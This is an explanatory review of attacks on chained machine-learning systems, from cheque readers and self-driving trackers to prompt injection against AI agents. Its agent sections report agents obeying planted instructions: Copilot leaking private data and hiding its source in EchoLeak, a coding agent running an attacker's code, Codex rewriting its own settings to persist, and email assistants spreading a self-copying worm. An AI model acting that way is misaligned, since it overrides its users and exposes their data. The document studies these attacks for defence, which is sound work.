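Hiding confidence scores would stop the black-box version of the distance attack that Liu and colleagues tested, because its search uses those scores. An attacker could switch to a label-only search, but *OSLO* (2024) notes that such attacks typically need many queries and find few members at low false-alarm rates. Hiding the scores may therefore make a query limit more effective.

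Property inference is harder to detect because the attacker does most of the work offline, by training shadow models, and then sends the target a fixed set of ordinary-looking pictures.

### Do these results apply to language models?

None of these experiments were run against a language model, and some of the methods would be difficult to transfer to one. Text changes in whole words or word fragments, so it has no direct equivalent of a small change in pixel values, and training 1,000 shadow copies of a large language model would be far too expensive for most attackers. Using some known training records to identify others seems more promising, but attackers would need a cheaper method than repeated training.

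*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies a different case, in which several language-model agents each hold part of the information about a person. An attacker questions them in turn and combines their answers to infer a sensitive fact that no single agent can reveal. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan for the questions, so the test estimates how much a well-prepared attacker could learn, not how often an attacker would find such a plan.

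## How does an attack pass through a system of several models?

Many products run models in series, with each model working on the previous one's output. A cheque reader, for example, may use one model to find the amount on a photographed cheque and crop the photograph to it, and a second model to read the digits. An attacker who wants the system to read a different amount has to make the change in the full photograph, but the change has to make the second model misread the cropped version.

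If h₁ is the first model and h₂ is the second, the system's answer to an input *x* is

y = h₂( h₁(x) )

Suppose the attacker finds a small change δ that makes h₂ misread the crop, and adds δ to the matching part of the photograph. The attack reliably carries over if

h₁(x + δ) = h₁(x) + δ

This may not hold, because δ affects the first model too. If that model now crops the photograph slightly differently, the digits shift or change size and δ may no longer fool the reader. A first model that rescales a picture or rewrites a text can also destroy the attacker's change.

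The attacker alters the input only once, but a defender can treat the attack as a chain because the second model's error depends on the first model's output. A later section covers agents that exchange messages, which also form a series of models.

### How much a change can grow

A model's gain is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If the two models have gains L₁ and L₂, then

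change in the output ≤ L₁ × L₂ × change in the input

If two models have gains of 2 and 3, a change of 0.01 can grow to at most 2 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.06 after passing through both. The limit rises quickly with more models. Ten models with a gain of 2 each could magnify a change up to 1,024 times.

Real systems usually stay well below this limit, because each gain describes a model's worst case and the worst cases rarely coincide. Suppose the input is a pair of numbers. The first model doubles the first number and halves the second, and the second model halves the first number and triples the second. Their gains are 2 and 3, but together they leave the first number unchanged and multiply the second by 1.5, so a change of 0.01 in either number grows to at most 0.015.

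The bound also helps little with components whose output can change abruptly. A tiny change in a picture can make a detector stop reporting a car, so no useful gain exists for that step.

### Imitating only the last model

*Keep on Swimming* (Collado and Stangl, 2024) studies an attacker who can query both models but can build a surrogate only for the last one. This could happen if the last model resembles a public one and the first is proprietary. The method repeats four steps.

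1. Run the first model on the picture and take its crop.
2. Use the surrogate to alter the crop slightly, towards the wrong answer.
3. Paste the altered crop back into the picture and run the first model again.
4. Stop if the system gives the wanted answer. Otherwise keep altering the crop, and if the first model now crops a different area, continue from that one.

The attacker doesn't need to know how the first model chooses its crop, only when the choice changes.

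The researchers tested the method on a cheque reader built from two public models, one that finds text and one that reads handwriting. In each of 20 attempts, they tried to make the system read a particular wrong amount, such as 100.00 instead of 79.12. They compared the method with a plain attack on the last model and with an attack that averages over ten random crops to make the change less sensitive to cropping.

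| Attack | Success rate | Average squared change to the picture | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attack on the last model | 5% | 0.39 | 50 seconds |
| Attack averaged over random crops | 25% | 0.53 | 375 seconds |
| *Keep on Swimming* | 80% | 0.48 | 85 seconds |

The first model can undo much of the plain attack. When the researchers gave the altered crop directly to the last model, its reading was on average 0.7 characters away from the target amount. When they gave the whole cheque to the system, the reading was 4.8 characters away.

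Collado and Stangl claim that their changes are 9.4% smaller than those of the best earlier method. That holds against the attack averaged over crops, but their changes were about 23% larger than those of the plain attack. The success rates are also imprecise because they are based on only 20 attempts. The standard 95% interval is about 56% to 94% for the new method and 9% to 49% for the averaged attack, so the new method probably does have a higher success rate, but how much higher is uncertain.

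The 80% figure may also be too high for an attacker with a true surrogate. The researchers prepared the attack using part of the target's own text reader, so they avoided most of the losses that occur when adversarial examples transfer from a copy. The other two methods had the same advantage, so this doesn't favour theirs.

The attacker must also be able to put the first model's output back into the original input. This is easy with a crop and should be possible when a language model extracts quotations from a document for another model to use. It is much harder if the first model produces a summary or a single number. Collado and Stangl expect the attack to extend to language models and agents but did not test this.

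A defender could try hiding the first model's output, so that the attacker sees only the final answer and has more trouble telling whether the crop has moved. The researchers also tried an attack that used only the system's final answers, but it reached the amount the attacker wanted only with changes that a person would notice.

### From a wrong detection to a wrong track

Self-driving vehicles have traditionally used a longer series of components. A detector finds objects in each camera frame, and a tracker links the detections into paths. Another component predicts where the objects will go, and a planner decides how to steer and brake.

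Detectors make occasional mistakes, so trackers wait before acting on a change. According to *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), recommended settings for a 30-frame-per-second camera start a track after 6 frames with a detection and delete it after 60 frames without one. An attacker who only hides a car from the detector therefore has to succeed for 60 frames in a row, or two seconds.

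Jia and colleagues conclude that such an attack must fool the detector in more than 98% of frames. Even 98% may be too low, because an attack with that success rate would fool 60 consecutive frames only about 30% of the time if frames were independent. In practice, failures tend to cluster, for example at certain distances, so the actual chance could be higher or lower.

The researchers found a much faster attack, which they call *tracker hijacking*. An adversarial patch on a car hides it from the detector and creates a false detection slightly to one side, close enough for the tracker to match it to the car's existing track. The tracker uses the shift to update its estimate of the car's speed and direction, so the track starts to drift away from the car.

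When the attack stops, the detector detects the car again, but the car may be too far from its old track for the tracker to match them. The false track can last for another 60 frames, while the real car has no track for 6 frames. A parked car could appear to pull out in front of the vehicle, or a car ahead could briefly disappear.

With three altered frames, hijacking succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most about 25% for an attack that only hid the car. The tracker can therefore tolerate dozens of missed detections, but three carefully placed false detections can cause two seconds of error.

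These results come from 20 video clips that the researchers selected by hand and altered digitally. An attack counted as successful if the tracker could no longer match the car to an existing track. The test did not include a planner or brakes, so it doesn't show how often hijacking would cause an emergency stop or a crash.

Prediction can magnify an error further. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers and maps how errors travel from sensors to driving decisions. In one example, attackers target lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They have difficulty creating a false object within 5 metres of a modern sensor, where it would directly cause hard braking. A false car farther away is easier to create. If the false car moves consistently over many frames, the vehicle may predict that the car will cross its path, and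 brake. But the attacker has to keep the error going, and one reviewed study found that misleading prediction for six frames was much harder than for one.

### When a later component absorbs the error

An attack that often fools the detector may still have no effect on the vehicle. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs with adversarial patches from earlier papers and filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away. They then reproduced the measured detection error rates in a simulated vehicle with a tracker, planner and controls. None of the five combinations of attack and detector made the vehicle run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

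The patches worked mostly at long range, where the vehicle did not yet need to react. At 30 miles per hour, it needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one attack, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker was following the sign in time for the vehicle to stop.

The researchers then redesigned two of the attacks to concentrate on the distances that matter for braking. The table shows results at 25 miles per hour, with ten simulated runs per row.

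| Detector | Attack | Detector misses the sign | Vehicle runs the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Original | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLOv2 | Redesigned | 87.8% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | Original | 53.3% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | Redesigned | 70.4% | 40% |

An attack with a 71.2% success rate against one detector caused no violations, while an attack with a 70.4% success rate against another caused four in ten runs. The success rate averaged over all distances is therefore a poor predictor of what the vehicle will do.

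The 71.2% figure also overstates the patch's effect. YOLOv2 never detected even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, and averaging its misses on unaltered signs in the same way gives about 66%. The original patch therefore added only about 5 percentage points.

Other tests by Wang and colleagues show that later components don't always compensate for the error. When they made the vehicle brake more gently, it had to start braking sooner, so one original attack caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker's settings. An earlier attack that hides pedestrians with a printed T-shirt caused collisions in about 47% of runs, and the redesigned version did so in about 82%.

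The simulation also dropped detections at random, using the rate measured at each distance. A real patch might fail or succeed for many frames in a row, and trackers handle long runs of missed detections worst. The original attacks might therefore do better on a real road than in this test.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes commercial systems that can tolerate errors in another way, by storing a sign in memory until the vehicle has passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, the attack has to succeed at every moment when a detection could enter the memory. This design could help an attacker who wants the system to detect a false sign, since one detection might be enough for the system to store it.

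Combining sensors helps too, because a camera may still detect an object that an attacker has hidden from the lidar. However, Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that, of 59 attacks on detection or localization, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that combines sensors. An earlier survey, *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022), found that 74.6% of the work it covered tested only one component. Most published success rates are therefore weak evidence of whether a vehicle would behave dangerously.

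### Driving systems trained as a whole

Results about separate trackers may not apply to newer vehicles. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a shift from modular designs to end-to-end systems, which developers train to turn sensor data into driving decisions. Some end-to-end systems still contain specialised modules, but others have no separate tracker with fixed rules for ignoring brief errors.

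An attacker with white-box access to an end-to-end system can target the driving decision directly. The attack in *Off the Rails* (2026) alters camera images to change the planned path, for example by making the vehicle drift sideways or brake suddenly. The attacker doesn't have to cause a particular detection error and rely on it carrying through the later components.

Such a system might still learn to ignore brief errors, so researchers have to measure its driving over time. *AD²* (2026) reports tests in which the vehicle's actions affect what it sees next and the interval between attacks on the camera varies. The tests measure traffic violations and how much of the route the vehicle completes. These measures give better evidence of danger than a change in one planned path, which the vehicle might correct a moment later.

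### Why a series of certified classifiers can fail

Developers also put models in series to make a system safer. Some classifiers can *certify* an answer, which means proving that no change to the input within a limit ε would alter the answer. A certificate is sound if this guarantee always holds. No single classifier can certify every input, so a *cascading ensemble* tries several in a fixed order. It returns the first certified answer and presents that classifier's certificate as its own. If no classifier can certify its answer, the ensemble returns the last one's answer without a certificate.

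Mangal, Wang and colleagues proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2023) that the ensemble's certificate can be false even when every classifier's own certificates are sound. For example, suppose *x* is a picture of a 3 and *x′* is a slightly altered version within the limit ε.

| Picture | Classifier A, tried first | Classifier B, tried second | Ensemble's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
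| x | "8", not certified | "3", certified | "3", certified |
| x′ | "8", certified | "3", not certified | "8", certified |

B's answer stays the same, as certified, and A had no certificate for *x*, so neither classifier has violated a certificate. But the small change lets A certify its answer, so the ensemble never runs B. The ensemble's answer changes from 3 to 8 despite the certificate, because the certificates cover each classifier's answer but not the choice of which classifier decides.

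Mangal and colleagues built an attack that searches for such changes. It tries either to stop the earlier classifiers from certifying their answers, so that a later one with a different answer takes over, or to make an earlier classifier certify a wrong answer. They tested it on ensembles that Wong and colleagues published in 2018. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model both classifies correctly and certifies.

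| Dataset and limit ε | Certified accuracy of the best single classifier | Certified accuracy claimed by the ensemble | Share of those claims broken | Ensemble's accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 56.21% | 65.41% | 88.87% | 7.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 10.47% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.58% | 28.32% | 16.00% | 23.79% |

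The paper's main result comes from the first row, where accuracy fell as low as 11%, compared with the ensemble's claimed 97%. The attack found adversarial examples for up to 88% of the images that an ensemble had classified correctly and certified.

The high rates on MNIST may come from how Wong and colleagues trained the ensembles. They trained each later classifier only on pictures that the earlier ones could not certify, so it may do badly on ordinary pictures. If so, an attacker only has to stop the earlier classifiers from certifying an ordinary picture, which leaves the decision to a later classifier that is poorly suited to it.

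In Mangal and colleagues' experiments, the ensemble's accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of its best single classifier in 7 of 15 comparisons, all on MNIST. It was higher in the other 8, including every test on CIFAR-10. These results don't support their claim that it is "almost always" lower. A stronger attack might reverse some of the 8 higher results, because the accuracy left after one attack is an upper limit on the model's true robustness. But even the CIFAR-10 ensembles gave false certificates, and a user can't tell which certificates to trust.

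### Voting as a repair

Mangal and colleagues propose letting all the classifiers vote. The label with the most votes wins, and the ensemble certifies it only if, for every other label *j*,

C_y > U + C_j

Here C_y is the number of certified votes for the winning label, C_j is the number of certified votes for label *j*, and U is the number of uncertified votes across all labels. A small change to the input can't move a certified vote. Even in the worst case, where it moves every uncertified vote to the strongest rival, the winning label still has more votes.

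Suppose three of five classifiers certify "3", one certifies "8", and one gives an uncertified answer. The ensemble can certify "3" because the three certified votes for it outnumber the other two votes combined. If one of those three votes were uncertified, this condition would fail, because there would be only two certified votes for "3" and three other votes.

The proof also covers votes with different weights. Mangal and colleagues prove that another repair is sound, a cascade that certifies a label only if more than half of the classifiers certify it. They present this cascade as another way to write voting with equal weights.

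Voting could in principle certify more pictures than any single classifier. Suppose three classifiers each certify the correct answer for 50 of 100 pictures, and 75 of the pictures are each certified by two classifiers. If the classifiers have equal votes, two of them form a majority, so the ensemble can certify all 75.

In the experiments, neither equal nor weighted voting certified more pictures correctly than the best single classifier. Equal voting among the published classifiers reduced certified accuracy on one MNIST test to 0.01%, because they rarely certified the same pictures. When the researchers learned the weights from data, one classifier usually got nearly all the weight. They also trained new classifiers on the full dataset, but these were too similar to improve on one another. Until someone trains classifiers that overlap more usefully in the pictures they certify, a developer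 who needs sound certificates would do at least as well with the best single classifier, which also takes less computation.

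## How does an injected instruction become a multi-stage attack on an agent?

A language model reads its whole input as one sequence of text. When an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, that sequence contains the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the messages themselves. The model may therefore follow an instruction that an attacker has planted in one of the messages, which is called prompt injection. If the model is running as an agent, the injection can give the attacker access to the tools needed for the next stage.

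### Why prompt injection works

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK: PIAtlas*, write the model's input as

C = (s, u, d)

Here *s* is the system prompt, the developer's instructions to the model, *u* is the user's message, and *d* is outside material such as web pages, retrieved documents and tool results. The model should follow *s* and *u* and treat *d* only as material to work on. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and writes the instruction into *u*. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the instruction in *d*, and the user is the victim. Indirect injection matters more for agents because one planted web page can reach every user whose agent reads it.

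Developers train models to give these sources different levels of authority. The system prompt ranks above the user's message, and text from a web page or a tool should have no authority. But this ranking is only a learned tendency in the same model that reads the attacker's text. Damianakis and Psounis cite measurements showing that widely used models do not reliably separate instructions from data.

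Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, named it after SQL injection, an attack on databases. A program that pastes a visitor's text into a database command may run that text as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately. Developers have no equally reliable way to separate commands from other text for language models, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that free-form language is too flexible for strict format checks. According to Damianakis and Psounis, OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said publicly that defenders can contain prompt injection but not solve it.

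Most attempts fail. In data from two public competitions, about 2% of the distinct attack texts achieved their goal. But an attacker can try many texts and needs only one to work. Damianakis and Psounis also cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, about one in 100,000. They also cite Google's finding that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

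### The seven stages

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks that start with an injected prompt into seven stages. A kill chain describes an attack as ordered stages, which defenders use to decide where to stop it. The researchers call the malicious prompts "promptware" because they can do much of what malware does.

| Stage | What it needs | What it makes possible |
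|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Content that the attacker can write and the application will read | The attacker's instruction is in the model's input |
| Privilege escalation | That instruction, in a form that gets around the model's limits | Actions the model would otherwise refuse |
| Reconnaissance | A model that can report which files, tools and memory it has | A choice of next step in an unfamiliar application |
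| Persistence | A place where the application stores text and reads it again later | An attack that outlasts the session |
| Command and control | Persistence, and an application that fetches outside content | New instructions from the attacker at any time |
| Lateral movement | Shared data, messages or permissions | Access to other applications, agents or users |
| Action on the objective | Tools or data that serve the attacker's goal | Theft, fraud, running code or physical effects |

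Privilege escalation usually means a jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to do something its safety training or the developer's instructions would normally prevent. An attacker doesn't always need one. For example, an email agent is supposed to read messages and open files, so an instruction to do either may look like ordinary work.

An agent can also recognise an attack too late. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports a test in which researchers at Salt Labs emailed disguised code to Manus, an agent they had connected to Gmail. Manus ran the code while decoding the email and warned the owner afterwards. The developer has since fixed the flaw.

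In a conventional intrusion, the attacker does reconnaissance from outside before breaking in. In an attack on an agent, reconnaissance comes after entry, when the injected prompt gets the model to list what it can access. This helps when many different agents might read the same planted web page. An attacker who writes a prompt for one known product can test it in advance and skip reconnaissance.

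Lateral movement can happen on a single device, when one application opens another, or between people, when an agent writes text that someone else's agent later reads. Some injected prompts make the agent copy them into outgoing messages. The harm an attacker can do depends on the agent's permissions. A chatbot without tools can only produce bad text, while a coding agent with a command line can install software.

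Brodt and colleagues trace a 2025 attack on Google Assistant through five of the stages. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions in its title, and these enter the model's input when the victim asks about upcoming events. The instructions give the assistant a new role to get around its limits, and they stay in the calendar, so they can take effect again. The assistant then uses its permissions on the phone to open the Zoom app, which streams video of the victim.

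The assistant opens Zoom only after a later, ordinary message from the user. Brodt and colleagues explain that attackers use such delays against agents that settle on a plan before reading untrusted content. The injected instruction doesn't change the plan for the first request, but it is still present when the user sends the next one.

### How an instruction survives and takes new orders

Injected text can persist in two main ways. It can remain in a document, email or calendar entry until the application retrieves it, or it can enter the agent's long-term memory, which the application adds to every new conversation.

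Suppose users' questions lead the application to retrieve a planted document in a share *p* of sessions, independently each time. The chance that the application retrieves it at least once in *n* sessions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, the chance is 64% after 20 sessions. An attacker who can wait therefore doesn't need a high retrieval rate.

The model reads text stored in its memory whatever the user asks. Brodt and colleagues write that this kind of persistence guarantees reactivation, but the model is only certain to read the text again and may still refuse to follow it. In September 2024, a researcher showed that a web page could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it leak data from later conversations. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken agents in ten days, one of them through poisoned memory.

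Closing the conversation doesn't end an attack that relies on stored text. The defender has to find and delete that text, which may look like an ordinary note or email.

Command and control lets the attacker change the instructions after the injection. In a demonstration from October 2024, a planted memory contained an instruction for ChatGPT to keep checking a public web page for new instructions. The attacker could then edit the page instead of attacking the user again. This method fails if the application can't store the instruction or can't fetch the page.

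The only other example in the survey by Brodt and colleagues is Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot from January 2026. Copilot repeatedly fetched new prompts from the attacker's server, but only within the same session. Reprompt therefore had no persistence, if persistence means surviving beyond a single session. Remote control seems to need only a running session, although without lasting storage the attacker loses control when the session ends.

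### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was an attack chain against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email, files and chats. It allowed an outsider to steal private information by sending one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs built it.

An attacker sends an employee an email with hidden instructions. Later, the employee asks Copilot a work question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Copilot follows the instructions, picking out sensitive information and putting it in the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, the request carries the information to the attacker's server.

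Four safeguards failed along the way, and one that might have stopped the chain was missing.

| What the attacker needed | Safeguard | Why it didn't stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in Copilot's input | A classifier that looks for injected prompts | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| Private data in the same input | None that kept outside email apart from internal files | Copilot used both to answer the same question |
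| An outside address in the answer | A filter that removes outside links | The filter missed a less common way of writing a link |
| A request to the attacker's server | A browser policy that loads images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch outside addresses on request |
| No visible trace of the email | Copilot's references to its sources | The email told its reader not to mention it |

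The researchers removed the conditions for the attack one at a time. Their first version put the stolen data in an ordinary link, which the employee had to click. They then used an image, which needed no click, but the browser policy blocked it. They got around the policy through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but this worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Using the Teams service removed the need for an invitation.

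The final version, called "zero-click", still required the employee to use Copilot and Copilot to retrieve the email. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote one long email with sections on many common workplace topics. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics but gives no success rate, so we can't estimate how often the chain would have worked on a typical employee.

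Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known use against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is true in that it worked on a commercial product, but the only known attackers were researchers.

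Copilot had leaked data in a similar way before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a chain from February 2024 in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The attack worked only if the victim clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July, but less than a year later EchoLeak used another way to send the data out.

In ShadowLeak, a related chain from 2025, researchers hid instructions in an email that ChatGPT's Deep Research agent read through its connection to Gmail. The agent then visited the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or their company's monitoring. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

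Willison describes EchoLeak as an example of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. This description doesn't depend on ordered stages, and it explains why fixing a single link filter gave limited protection. All three conditions still held, so the attacker only had to find another way to send data out.

### The compromise of Cline

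On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI coding assistant with millions of installations. The attack probably began with a prompt injection against a different agent, which Cline's developers used to sort incoming problem reports. Khan had found the weakness in December, and *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes the attack chain it made possible.

1. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the sorting agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, would read its title. The agent could run commands, so an instruction in the title could make it run an attacker's code.
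2. The agent had few permissions of its own, but it shared a store of temporary files with the process that published Cline's nightly versions. The attacker's code could replace files in that store.
3. The publishing process loaded the altered files and ran the attacker's code, which could then steal the credentials for publishing Cline.
4. With those credentials, the attacker could release a new version under Cline's name.

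Khan tested the injection on a copy of Cline's project, and Claude ran the code in every attempt. According to the AI Incident Database, he said he did not conduct overt testing on Cline's own project.

Someone else did attack it. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted report from a public archive. An unknown user had filed it on 28 January with an injected instruction in the title and closed it about five minutes later. The wording followed Khan's tests, which had been publicly visible. Khan also found signs that someone had tampered with the shared files between 31 January and 3 February.

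This evidence doesn't prove that the injection gave the attacker the credentials. Khan calls the injection the most obvious path but says the first step is unclear. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) explains what an attacker could have done but doesn't say that the thief did it. Bargury is more confident. The timing and the copied wording make his explanation the most likely, but nobody has published a record of the agent running the attacker's code.

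The attacker's purpose is also uncertain. The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, and was otherwise the same as the previous release. The same account had attacked a test project at the software company New Relic a day earlier, and Bargury concludes that the account's owner was probably hunting for bugs to report. The attack on Cline was still unauthorised and affected a real product. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline replaced the version. Some downloads may have been automated, so the number of affected developers could be lower.

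Cline could have stopped the chain after the injection succeeded. Khan reported the weakness on 1 January and tried several times to reach the developers, but they acted only when he published it on 9 February. They removed the agent within 30 minutes and started replacing the exposed credentials. They replaced those for two stores that distribute Cline's editor extension, and Rizwan reports no unauthorised releases there. For npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, they deleted the wrong credential. Eight days later, someone used the exposed one to publish the altered version.

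Only the first step was an attack on machine learning, and the rest was conventional hacking. The injection let an outsider run code inside Cline's development process. How much damage could follow depended on the shared files and the credentials.

### Later attacks on agents

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (October 2026) reported another attempt outside the laboratory. Forever Security found a planted instruction file on a customer's computer, aimed at OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but told the agent to install a malicious package. The company's software blocked it, and nobody knows how the file got there.

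When the company tested the file, Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. It first changed its own settings for the whole computer, so that every later Codex session would run the attacker's command too. This lets the attack persist without poisoned memory or retrieved documents. The attack works only if the user opens Codex in a folder that it already trusts. Most tests used a harmless substitute for the malware.

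The researchers wrote their own file to attack Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In about half of the tests, the agent changed a setting so that its requests, along with the user's login token, went to the researchers' server. They could use the token to take over the account. The next time the agent started in the same folder, the changed setting also let their server pose as the AI model and send it commands. The success rate comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks, and other researchers would need to confirm it.

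*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection.

### Are attacks using more stages?

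Brodt and colleagues examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which of the seven stages each one included.

| Period | Attacks | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Share with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 58% |
| 2025 and January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 71% |

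Of the 36 attacks, 22 had four or five stages (the figure in the paper's abstract is "at least twenty-one"), and none had more. Seventeen included persistence, 11 lateral movement, two command and control, and one reconnaissance.

Most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, when the average number of stages rose from 2.7 to 3.8. It then rose only to 4.0 in the last period. The 2.7 average is based on just three attacks. The rise from 58% to 71% is also fragile, because counting one more stage in two of the three-stage attacks from 2024 would raise that year's share to 75%.

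Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent cases, and a chain with many stages is more likely to become prominent than a simple one. Most of the 36 cases are demonstrations by researchers, who have a reason to look for new and longer chains. Twelve come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger. Three of the nine five-stage attacks come from earlier papers by Ben Nassi, who is also an author of the survey. The table is therefore good evidence of what is possible, but it doesn't measure how often criminals use such chains or how often the chains succeed.

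Brodt and colleagues also decided which stages each attack included, and some of these decisions are debatable. They count EchoLeak as a four-stage attack, partly because the email could wait in the mailbox. But they don't count the poisoned web pages used against Bing Chat in 2023 as persistence, even though those pages could also wait for a reader. If we leave out persistence that depends on retrieval, 17 attacks still have at least four stages. The shares fall to 42% for 2024 and 57% for the last period, so the upward trend remains, but longer chains look less routine.

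EchoLeak's privilege escalation stage is also doubtful. Brodt and colleagues define this stage as jailbreaking, but they apply the label to Copilot's automatic mixing of the outside email with internal data. That mixing gave the attacker's text access to private information, but it wasn't a jailbreak.

### Does a linear kill chain fit these attacks?

The seven stages often overlap or happen out of order. In EchoLeak, the email waited in the mailbox before Copilot read it, so the stage that Brodt and colleagues call persistence began before initial access was complete. In the attack on Claude Code, one changed setting served several stages. In the likely Cline chain, running code was both the goal of the injection and the start of a conventional attack.

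A single stage can also contain several obstacles. The attacker in EchoLeak had to get past the link filter and the browser policy to act on the objective, and also wanted to keep the email out of Copilot's references. A defender who treated this as one stage could miss places to stop the theft.

Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and they offer the kill chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy".

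The stages are useful if defenders use them as a checklist. Someone reviewing an agent can ask whether outsiders can write to anything it reads, whether it can save text for later, and what it can do without approval. Brodt and colleagues point out that an agent vulnerable to injection is a smaller risk if it has neither lasting memory nor powerful tools than if it has both. Damianakis and Psounis instead classify attacks by how the injected text is constructed, which is more useful for testing a filter but doesn't show what an attacker can do once the text gets through.

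The reply is weaker as a defence of counting stages. If attackers can merge or skip stages, an attack with five isn't necessarily more advanced than one with three. More stages don't necessarily mean more harm, either. Brodt and colleagues count only the part of an attack that works through prompts, so they count three stages in each of two demonstrations that went on to install conventional malware under an attacker's remote control. By the same rule, the likely Cline chain would have at most three stages, fewer than most attacks in the last period, yet it led to thousands of downloads of an unauthorised release.

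## How does one compromised agent spread the attack to others?

Lateral movement between agents can continue without further action by the attacker if each compromised agent passes on the attacker's instructions. For example, an email assistant might repeat a planted instruction in a reply, and the recipient's assistant might then repeat it in emails it writes for its own user.

The spread has three conditions:

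- The agent repeats the harmful text, or passes on a file or link that contains it.
- The copy reaches another agent.
- That agent acts on the copy and repeats it in turn.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, express a self-copying prompt as a formula. If G is the language model and ‖ joins pieces of text, then

G( a₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ b₁ ) → a₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p ‖ b₂

Here *j* is a jailbreak, *r* is an instruction to copy the prompt, and *m* is a harmful task with the result *p*. The ordinary text around them, *a* and *b*, can differ between messages. Because the output contains *j*, *r* and *m* unchanged, it can serve as the next model's malicious input.

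*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) concerns a program that uses a language model to work out how to break into each computer it reaches. This threat differs from a self-copying prompt, which is only text and relies on the victims' own models to carry out its instructions.

### A worm among email assistants

Cohen and colleagues built an email assistant around Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested it on real emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. Each employee's database held 100 of these emails and one infected email, which contained the attacker's prompt. When the assistant drafted a message, it retrieved related emails and gave them to the model. If these included the infected email, the prompt was meant to make the model copy both the prompt and private information from the other emails into the draft. The private information would therefore go to the message's recipient,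 not to the attacker.

With 20 retrieved emails, the whole sequence worked in about 20% of drafts when the assistant wrote a reply or expanded a user's text, and less often when it had only a subject line. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new assistant about once every five emails.

That estimate is probably too high for an ordinary mailbox. Twenty emails were about a fifth of each test database, but would be 0.2% of a mailbox with 10,000 emails, so the assistant would retrieve the infected one less often. The user also has to send the draft, and might notice the strange text in it.

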